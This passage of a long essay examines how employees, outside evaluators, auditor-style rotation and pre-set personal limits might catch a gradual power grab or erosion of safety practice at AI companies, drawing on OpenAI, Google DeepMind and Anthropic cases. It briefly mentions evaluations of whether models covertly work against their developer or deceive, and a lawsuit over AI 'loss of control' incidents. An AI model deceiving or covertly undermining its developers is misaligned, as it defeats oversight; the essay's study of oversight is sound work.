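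The largest staff revolt at an AI company was in defense of its chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and three days later employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* notes that Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman says about 95% of employees signed. Microsoft guaranteed a job to anyone who left. Altman returned within days, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of mass departures had finally forced the board to give way.

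OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and its directors thought they were exercising a check on a chief executive who had not been honest with them. Their evidence was a pattern of behavior. thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, drawing on a New Yorker article, describes seventy pages of Slack messages that Sutskever had compiled and sent as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. The board did not publish this material, so employees saw a leader they liked suddenly removed with little explanation.

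The episode suggests that people may be alarmed by whoever acts suddenly. A leader who gradually escapes oversight might benefit, because directors who finally use their power to stop the leader may look like the ones staging a coup. The episode is not evidence that Altman was seizing power, and whether the board was right is a separate question.

Employees also had personal reasons to sign. The crisis endangered their jobs and the value of their shares, and with nearly everyone's name on the letter, anyone who did not sign would have stood out. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many signers had weighed the board's case.

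In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between the freedom to criticize the company and the shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Within days, OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its paperwork and would not enforce it against people who had signed. It released former employees from the agreement except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reports that Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision.

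Employees had seen the terms individually as they left, when it was harder to discuss them with colleagues. The terms had not suddenly become harsher when Vox published its report, but current staff could now see that they would one day face them too. At least one person had already refused to sign and said it had cost them shares worth several times their family's net worth, but this alone had not changed the policy.

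Speaking openly remained difficult even after OpenAI withdrew the agreements. In a June 2024 letter, current and former employees called for stronger whistleblower protection. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024).

### The case that objections work

Wiblin argues in an essay on holding AI companies to account (80,000 Hours, November 3, 2026) that pressure from staff, journalists and outside experts has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says this is because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear they will lose staff or struggle to recruit if employees come to see them as the "bad guys".

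OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 supports his case. The company announced it on a Friday, shortly after Altman publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI published some of the contract on Saturday and, after employees and outsiders complained, announced stronger wording against surveillance on Monday. Gold (2026) reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Altman told staff rushing the deal had been a mistake. But the new wording he posted did not mention autonomous weapons, so the company answered only part of the criticism.

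Staff also objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation. In May 2026 employees pressed the company to explain its links to the group, and many were pleased when OpenAI distanced itself from the group in a June 1 statement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* later reported that one of the group's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say" in it. The June statement may have reassured staff before they had all the facts.

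By October, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a further $25 million. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) reports that employees had warned managers that people might leave for Anthropic, which is the kind of pressure Wiblin describes. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports Brockman's own reason, which was that the donations were "so much of a distraction".

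Wiblin also describes a case in which secrecy kept staff from objecting to a proposal until it leaked. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary, with one court's approval, could halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would expire after 45 days. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting state laws. Wiblin thought the planned changes still gave states no power to stop training, and he urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

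OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang is the clearest evidence against his optimism. The three said they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and that their former colleagues no longer knew where they stood, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. CBS News reports that OpenAI, in reply, said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described.

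If the researchers are right, a company can change what counts as normal for objectors as well as for leaders, so that talking to an outside safety group is acceptable one month and grounds for dismissal the next. On OpenAI's account, the rules did not change. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the letter asking OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help either way, because employees now have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

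### What made these decisions visible

A dispute over a contract clause at Google DeepMind helps distinguish some of the possible causes. In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. Current employees in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

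These employees had the relevant document all along, and paid attention to it when someone else told them why it mattered. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned, had formally raised the clause in September and said nothing changed. Nine days after he posted it online and the BBC interviewed Liguori, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also changed its terms for new employees, but not its existing contracts.

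| Decision | Sudden? | Document? | Personal stake? | Outside revelation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven (2018) | No | Not decisive | Staff were helping with military work | Partly | Google gave up the contract |
| OpenAI's board fires Altman (2023) | Yes | The board kept its evidence private | Jobs and shares | No | Altman returned |
| OpenAI's exit agreements (2024) | No | Yes | Shares and freedom to speak | Yes | OpenAI dropped the clause |
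| OpenAI's Pentagon contract (2026) | Yes | Yes | Reputation and conscience | No | OpenAI changed some wording |
| Brockman's donations (2026) | No | Not decisive | The company's reputation | Partly | He dropped plans for a second donation |
| Google DeepMind's contract clause (2026) | No | Yes | Freedom to speak | Yes | Google partly retreated |

The only feature common to every case is some kind of stake, which is easy to find once people have objected. Suddenness helped provoke objections in two cases, and in one of them it turned staff against the board. Documents helped when they contained something specific that the company could withdraw. In both disputes over the freedom to criticize, staff pressure grew after an outsider or former employee made the terms public.

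The table includes only cases that people noticed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often staff catch gradual changes. Most of the decisions were also easy to reverse, and employees did not make a chief executive give up control over models, records or auditors in any of them.

Most employees at the invented company would probably not find any one of the six changes alarming enough to resist, although a lawyer or an auditor might object to one of the last two. None of the changes is sudden, and only the loss of access to test results affects everyone personally. Different people also hold the relevant documents. The engineers who run the executives' model don't attend the audit committee, and the auditors may never have heard about the exemption from review.

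A journalist or departing employee who described all six changes together could alarm far more people. The disputes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that staff can react within days once they see what an arrangement means for them. But the journalist or employee would first have to know about all six changes, and at this company perhaps only the chief executive does.

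## New staff, rotation and outside reviewers

An engineer who joined that company after the sixth change might assume that the resulting arrangements are normal at AI companies. A recruit from a bank might be startled that the auditors answer to the person they audit. That surprise could act as a reset, meaning anything that makes people judge present practice by an earlier or outside standard again. Companies can seek resets by hiring, rotating the people in sensitive posts and bringing in outside reviewers, but any of these newcomers can also take present practice as normal.

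### Recruits who never saw the old practice

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay arguing that each generation of scientists takes as its baseline the fish stocks it found at the start of its career. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists measure later losses from the smaller number. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. A scientist who had never seen tuna there would have no reason to count their absence as a loss.

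In the earlier model of a moving baseline, each observer's standard shifts toward current practice. But Pauly's scientists could keep their standards fixed for life, and the profession would still lose track of the total decline. Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) called this loss "generational amnesia" and used "personal amnesia" for people who forget what they saw themselves. They warned that researchers must first establish that the environment changed, because older people may misremember the past as better than it was.

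Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested Pauly's idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Older fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as younger fishers had on theirs. A long career offers more chances of an exceptional day, so that comparison probably overstates the decline. A more telling result is that few young fishers knew the large fish had ever been common, although older people in their own communities remembered them.

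Samuel Turvey and colleagues found something similar along China's Yangtze River in 2010. More than 70% of their interviewees under 40 had never heard of the Yangtze paddlefish, a giant fish that had become rare only a few decades earlier. But people of all ages knew the river was in decline. Recruits at an AI company might likewise sense that caution is slipping without knowing which safeguards used to exist.

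A fast-growing company goes through generations much faster than a fishing village. If headcount doubles in a year and nobody leaves, half the staff have less than a year's memory of the company. If headcount keeps doubling and a share *a* of the existing staff leaves each year, the share of today's staff who were there *t* years ago is:

share = ((1 − a)/2)^t

| How long ago | If nobody leaves | If 10% leave each year |
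|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 45% |
| 2 years | 25% | 20% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 9% |
| 3.5 years | 9% | 6% |

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he said that after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving staff. He would have joined in about the spring of 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 after six months of testing. Even someone who had been there as long as he had might know about that testing mainly from other people's accounts.

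Growth can hide a gradual change even from staff who never adapt to it. Suppose practice moves one unit every six months, and each employee becomes alarmed when it is five units from where it was on their first day. That takes two and a half years, and at a company that doubles every year, only about 18% of staff have been there that long. Those employees can help if they tell recruits what has changed, which the older fishers had evidently not done often enough.

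### How recruits learn what is normal

Recruits do bring their own standards, but a 1961 laboratory experiment suggests that a group's existing standard can survive several rounds of turnover. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People on their own typically thought it had moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted accomplices who claimed 15 or 16 inches, then replaced the group's members one at a time. After the last accomplice left, the groups kept giving inflated estimates for another four or five rounds of replacement before returning to normal.

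Each recruit partly accepted the group's false standard and partly corrected it. They could correct it because they saw the light for themselves. A new employee can't judge in the same way how many weeks a safety test should take, unless they have done similar work elsewhere. The laboratory groups also had no bosses, bonuses or deadlines that gave people a reason to keep the inflated figure.

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three ways recruits come to take part in misconduct when an organization does have such incentives. In co-optation, rewards change recruits' beliefs, so they start to justify practices that benefit them. In incrementalism, they begin with minor acts and move on to worse ones. In compromise, they end up in misconduct while trying to solve a real dilemma, as when a politician does a favor for a donor to win support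 for a good cause. Veterans act as though nothing is wrong and encourage recruits to blame their doubts on inexperience.

Ashforth and Anand based this account on earlier theory and known cases of corruption, so it does not show how often recruits resist. It also concerns organizations where misconduct is already routine. But recruits' doubts are easy to dismiss as inexperience wherever the work is unfamiliar to them, and a recruit at an AI company may be unable to tell a strange but sensible rule from a bad one.

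Recruits who do speak up may not persuade anyone. Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine (2004) had small teams carry out a simulated air-surveillance task, then sent in a newcomer who proposed a different strategy. Teams were more likely to adopt the proposal if they had failed so far, and if the experimenters had assigned their original strategy instead of letting them choose it. Neither condition applies to a company whose launches have gone well under procedures its staff designed, so its staff may be less open to a newcomer's proposal.

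Secrecy makes it even harder for recruits to compare the company with anything else. A former OpenAI employee described safety procedures there as "very siloed" and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A company could ask recruits to write down what surprises them in their first month and send it to someone outside their team. It would have to ask before they learn which questions sound naive.

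### What auditors learned from rotation

Accounting regulators require auditors to rotate because they fear that an auditor who checks the same client for years will stop questioning it. Since 2003, American rules have required the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. European rules go further and require listed companies to change their audit firm, usually after ten years.

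Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) had unusually direct evidence from China: data on the corrections auditors made to clients' draft accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year after a compulsory rotation, which suggests that the new partner looked at the accounts afresh. They also made corrections more often in the departing partner's last year, perhaps because that partner knew someone else would soon read the files. If so, rotation can work before the new partner arrives.

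Evidence from other countries is weaker. In Australian audits from 1995, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) found that partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. They found no link between long service and unusual accounting entries, another common sign of poor auditing. In the United States, Henry Laurion and colleagues (2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner took over, but new errors were no less common. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used a regulator's data on many more audits and found that, on average, quality did not decline during a partner's term and the new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Audit firms seemed to manage handovers carefully to avoid disruption, but this might also pass the old partner's view of the client on to the new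 one.

Replacing the whole audit firm, which Italy has required for decades, is a larger reset and costs more. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New reviewers can notice what their predecessors overlooked, but they also miss things that experience would have taught them to check.

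OpenAI uses a much shorter cycle for its Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews models for severe risks. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". The leader at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years. Choosing veterans reduces the problems caused by inexperience, but a veteran is also likely to share the company's sense of what is normal. A leader who takes the practice they inherit as the starting point will also see only the changes that happen during their one-year term.

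Rotation can also give executives a routine way to replace a stubborn reviewer. A fixed term protects the reviewer only if executives cannot end it early. OpenAI changed the head of its preparedness team in July 2024 and again in early 2025, both times without a public announcement. Nothing in Obsolete's account suggests either change was a scheduled rotation, and the head who left the role in 2025 said he had chosen to return to hands-on work.

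Moving staff between teams may help most when those teams can't see each other's work. An auditor at the invented company who had once worked on the executives' model would know both that it existed and that nobody recorded its use, even if neither fact had seemed surprising at the time. The company's structure otherwise keeps those two facts separate.

### NASA's independent engineers

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a new safety office, but the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia found that safety staff still depended on funding from the programs they oversaw. The board wanted an authority that would not share the shuttle program's sense of what was normal, so it recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would own the technical standards, decide what counted as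 an anomaly, and have sole power to grant waivers from the standards.

That last power addressed a weakness that had contributed to both accidents. Marshall's managers had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and shuttle managers had downgraded foam loss before Columbia's last flight. In each case, the people responsible for launching also decided whether a warning sign was unusual. Under the board's proposal, they could still argue that damage was acceptable, but they would have to persuade someone who had nothing to gain from the launch.

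NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and later restructured it, leaving senior engineers outside the programs with the right to object and appeal. Its hardest early test came in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. Foam had come off the fuel tank again on the previous flight. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

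One safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, as NASA's own history shows. But unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision had heard the objection from the objectors themselves and had to answer for overruling it. Under the new arrangement, people at NASA still recognized the danger, and the agency's leader made the final choice. In a power grab, the leader would be the person under review, so independent staff would need someone above or outside the company to report to.

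### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Access to records is of limited use to outside reviewers who have no time to read them. In August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

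On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models and records. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies promised at the White House later that month to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

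By the start of December the companies had signed or begun the following arrangements.

| Evaluator | Company | Status | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Began in October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Began by October | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
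| Accenture | Anthropic | Early stage | Model tests, including attempts to make models misbehave | Less access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Signed in November, for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Signed in November | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
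| Transluce | OpenAI | Signed in November, with six weeks' work due to start in early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Signed in November | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. In 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using an unredacted copy, a draft of the company's internal review and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Six METR staff now have company computers and desks in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions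 in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

Such a team could piece together the six changes at the invented company. An engineer might mention the executives' model, and an auditor might mention the new reporting line. But the executives there stopped keeping records because the records contained legal advice, and METR cannot see legally privileged material at Anthropic. Companies have an ordinary reason for this exclusion, since sharing the material can forfeit the privilege, but someone with something to hide could also use it.

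OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

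An employee who was uneasy about an executive would find it hard to raise the concern through Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule guards against publishing rumors, but management would learn of a concern before the public did.

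Transluce can bypass OpenAI's management by taking disputes directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. Transluce also plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. These terms would help most if an executive tried to limit what Transluce saw, provided the committee was willing to confront the executive.

The larger gap is that the four assessments at OpenAI cover only whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. As thezvi points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They also don't cover who has sole use of a model or who can waive a review, so all four evaluators could do excellent work and still learn nothing about a gradual power grab.

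### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside evaluators need insiders who can tell them where to look. Tomek Korbak did this for METR and Redwood in August as OpenAI's technical contact for their investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026 OpenAI fired both of them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni says the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says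 she once needed the inbox for work and could not get IT to remove her access afterward.

OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their contact with an outside group. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The letter asked OpenAI to honor its pledge on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and let its safety staff talk openly with outside colleagues. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

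The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Korbak had criticized OpenAI openly while he worked there and had posted that he was glad to be allowed to, which suggests the company tolerated some dissent. Employers also have legal reasons to say little about why they fired someone. However, two of the three had just helped with an embarrassing investigation. An earlier researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board, which the company disputes. thezvi notes that OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case to say less about dismissals.

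Both accounts could be partly true. If staff had grown used to sharing more with outside groups than OpenAI's written policies allowed, and nobody had objected, a manager who suddenly enforced the policies would seem to be changing the rules. Normalization of deviance can leave well-meaning employees exposed, because a company that lets many people break a rule can later choose whom to punish for it.

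Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make outside evaluation harder. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In the week he left, Balesni saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised far more. thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody had a good answer. Balesni was judging access against a fixed standard, the September promise, and his departure leaves OpenAI with one fewer employee who does so.

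### How outsiders lose their distance

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison also points to a weakness of embedded reviewers, though Anthropic may not have intended that. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One Fed employee told his team that they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

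The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a critical finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. As in the dispute at OpenAI, outsiders could not easily tell whether the institution had fired an employee for poor performance or for being inconvenient.

Money is the most obvious source of influence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, although METR's *Featured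 Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given METR access and free use of their models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such ties can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. Anthropic and OpenAI, like the factories, chose all of their embedded evaluators.

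Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back, so it has a reason to avoid giving offense. METR's record so far suggests that it hasn't simply been captured. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access five months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review worked as a reset should, because METR applied the company's own standard and reached a less comfortable answer.

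Readers could not check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the company's faster progress would show others how to speed up too. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded program, so it is only indirect evidence of how that program will work.

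Evaluators can also adapt without any pressure. A team that sits among a company's staff for a year learns its vocabulary, likes some of its people and comes to see its routines as ordinary. If the team compares the company with its first report when it writes its second, its own baseline is moving too. Replacing the team from time to time would help, but experience would be lost, as it was at the Italian audit firms.

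American bank supervision suggests an alternative. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that the banks do not control. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because both had examined the same banks, comparing their ratings exposed a leniency that neither set of reports would have revealed alone. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies, but neither company yet has two evaluators examining the same question on a schedule that someone else sets.

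Government investigators do not need a company's permission to investigate it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator could only request. But California sued after the incidents had happened, and after a successful power grab, courts might be unable to enforce their orders.

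## Written limits and records of cumulative change

Balesni could tell that OpenAI was offering evaluators less access than Altman had promised because the promise was public and dated. Employees and companies can deliberately create similar fixed points of comparison by writing down limits before anyone is under pressure to relax them, and by recording how far practice has moved since a set date.

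### Personal limits

One proposal goes further than Davidson's advice to choose a line in advance. Employees of AI companies would set and publish two lines, a warning line at which they would seriously consider changing course and a quitting line at which they would leave.

A limit such as "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" may never trigger, because someone who has adapted to each change will not think the company is reckless. A limit that names a specific event is harder to miss: "If someone asks me to grant access to the training system without a second approval, I will refuse and tell the board's safety committee that day." An employee can still rewrite such a limit when the event happens, so it helps to give a dated copy, free of company secrets, to a friend outside the company who will ask about it.

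In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush recalls suggesting public red lines to an Anthropic researcher at a party. The researcher expected people to copy a boilerplate statement that had no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that staff declare every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. A regular review could catch changes that nobody foresaw. But employees whose standards have shifted will weigh the risks by their new standards, unless they begin each review by rereading their first statement.

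Events at Google DeepMind tested limits set in advance. In 2018, senior people there, including Demis Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company, resigned after Google signed its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), he reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of the 2025 change but said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He thinks that signers of the pledge should have explained how staying was consistent with it, said that they no longer held to it, or quit.

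Dean stayed at the time. He later left Google, but Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean cited a different reason, more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. Turner is an interested witness, and his claim that Dean never threatened to resign over the agreement is a guess.

The pledge was also easy to keep. A signer could argue that selling a general-purpose model to an army does not "support" a particular weapon. Signers promised not to do certain things themselves, but they did not specify how they would respond if their employer did them.

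Even a precise limit works only if the person who set it finds out that the company has reached it. Turner learned of the Pentagon agreement from a Signal group, and he says Google never announced it internally.

*What if AI safety employees unionised* points out another drawback of a quitting line, which is that people who resign lose their bargaining power with the company. They have more influence if they announce the line beforehand and the company would struggle to replace them. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he expected Google to ignore 100 research engineers quitting, but thought it might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. About 250 staff signed his petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines, but the agreement still went ahead.

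### Whether planning ahead helps people refuse

Psychologists call a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that" an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

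Later estimates are smaller. A 2024 review of 642 tests found an average effect of 0.36, and 0.27 for behavior alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. Correcting for possible bias gave overall estimates of 0.35 and 0.15. At 0.15, the average planner does better than about 56% of people without a plan, compared with 50% if planning had no effect. In a field trial before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats to plan when and how they would vote. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to receive a call and 42.9% among those who were not.

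Most of this research is about doing something one already wants to do. The closest evidence on stopping comes from Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*. They had 183 people choose a strategy for a general knowledge test and justify their choice in writing, which tends to make people stick with it. Some participants first repeated to themselves the goal of working only with the best strategy. Others added a plan either to switch strategy after disappointing feedback or to think about how the strategy had been going.

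Partway through, the researchers gave everyone the same made-up, disappointing score for the first half of the test. Participants' more recent results, also made up, had become either much worse or much better.

| Preparation | Switched after recent results got worse | Switched after recent results improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
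| Goal and plan to think | 70% | 35% |

Each percentage comes from only 22 to 24 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a good intention alone made almost no difference. People followed the plan to switch, which resembles a quitting line, at about the same rate whether or not things were improving. The plan to think, which resembles a warning line, left people free to respond to good news. That is sensible when the news is real, but a leader could exploit it by making a small concession just as staff began to reconsider. In a second study, time pressure strengthened the effect of the plan to switch but not the effect of the plan to think.

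If-then plans can also help groups pull back from a failing project. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015), 39 groups of three students acted as a city council committee funding a kindergarten that ran into trouble. All the groups aimed to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions, but only those that tied this aim to an if-then plan cut their spending as the news got worse. In a second study, with 46 groups, those with the plan held their spending steady while the others increased theirs, although the final-round difference between groups with the plan and groups with only the goal could have been due to chance. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) reports three experiments, two of them based on poker, in which planning to deliberate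 at a critical point also made people less likely to persist with a failing course.

The instruction to judge as someone "not responsible for earlier decisions" addresses a problem Gilbert saw in Milgram's experiments, where refusing to give the next shock meant admitting the last one was wrong. An employee reviewing the forty-first exception could ask what someone who had approved none of the first forty would do.

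These experiments differ greatly from a gradual power grab. Participants risked little, had no boss to defy and decided within a single session. The researchers also told them clearly when things had gone wrong, whereas an employee has to notice, months or years after writing the plan, that the event in it has happened.

Attaching a penalty to a promise can help people keep it, but few volunteer for one. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the effect persisted in a surprise test after a year.

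### Commitments that need outside consent

A company can agree not to loosen a rule without the consent of an outside party it does not control, such as a regulator or a partner with an enforceable contract. At least one outsider then learns of a proposed change before it takes effect. Anthropic needed no such consent to drop its pledge to pause. Turner concludes from his own campaign that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, followed by legislation.

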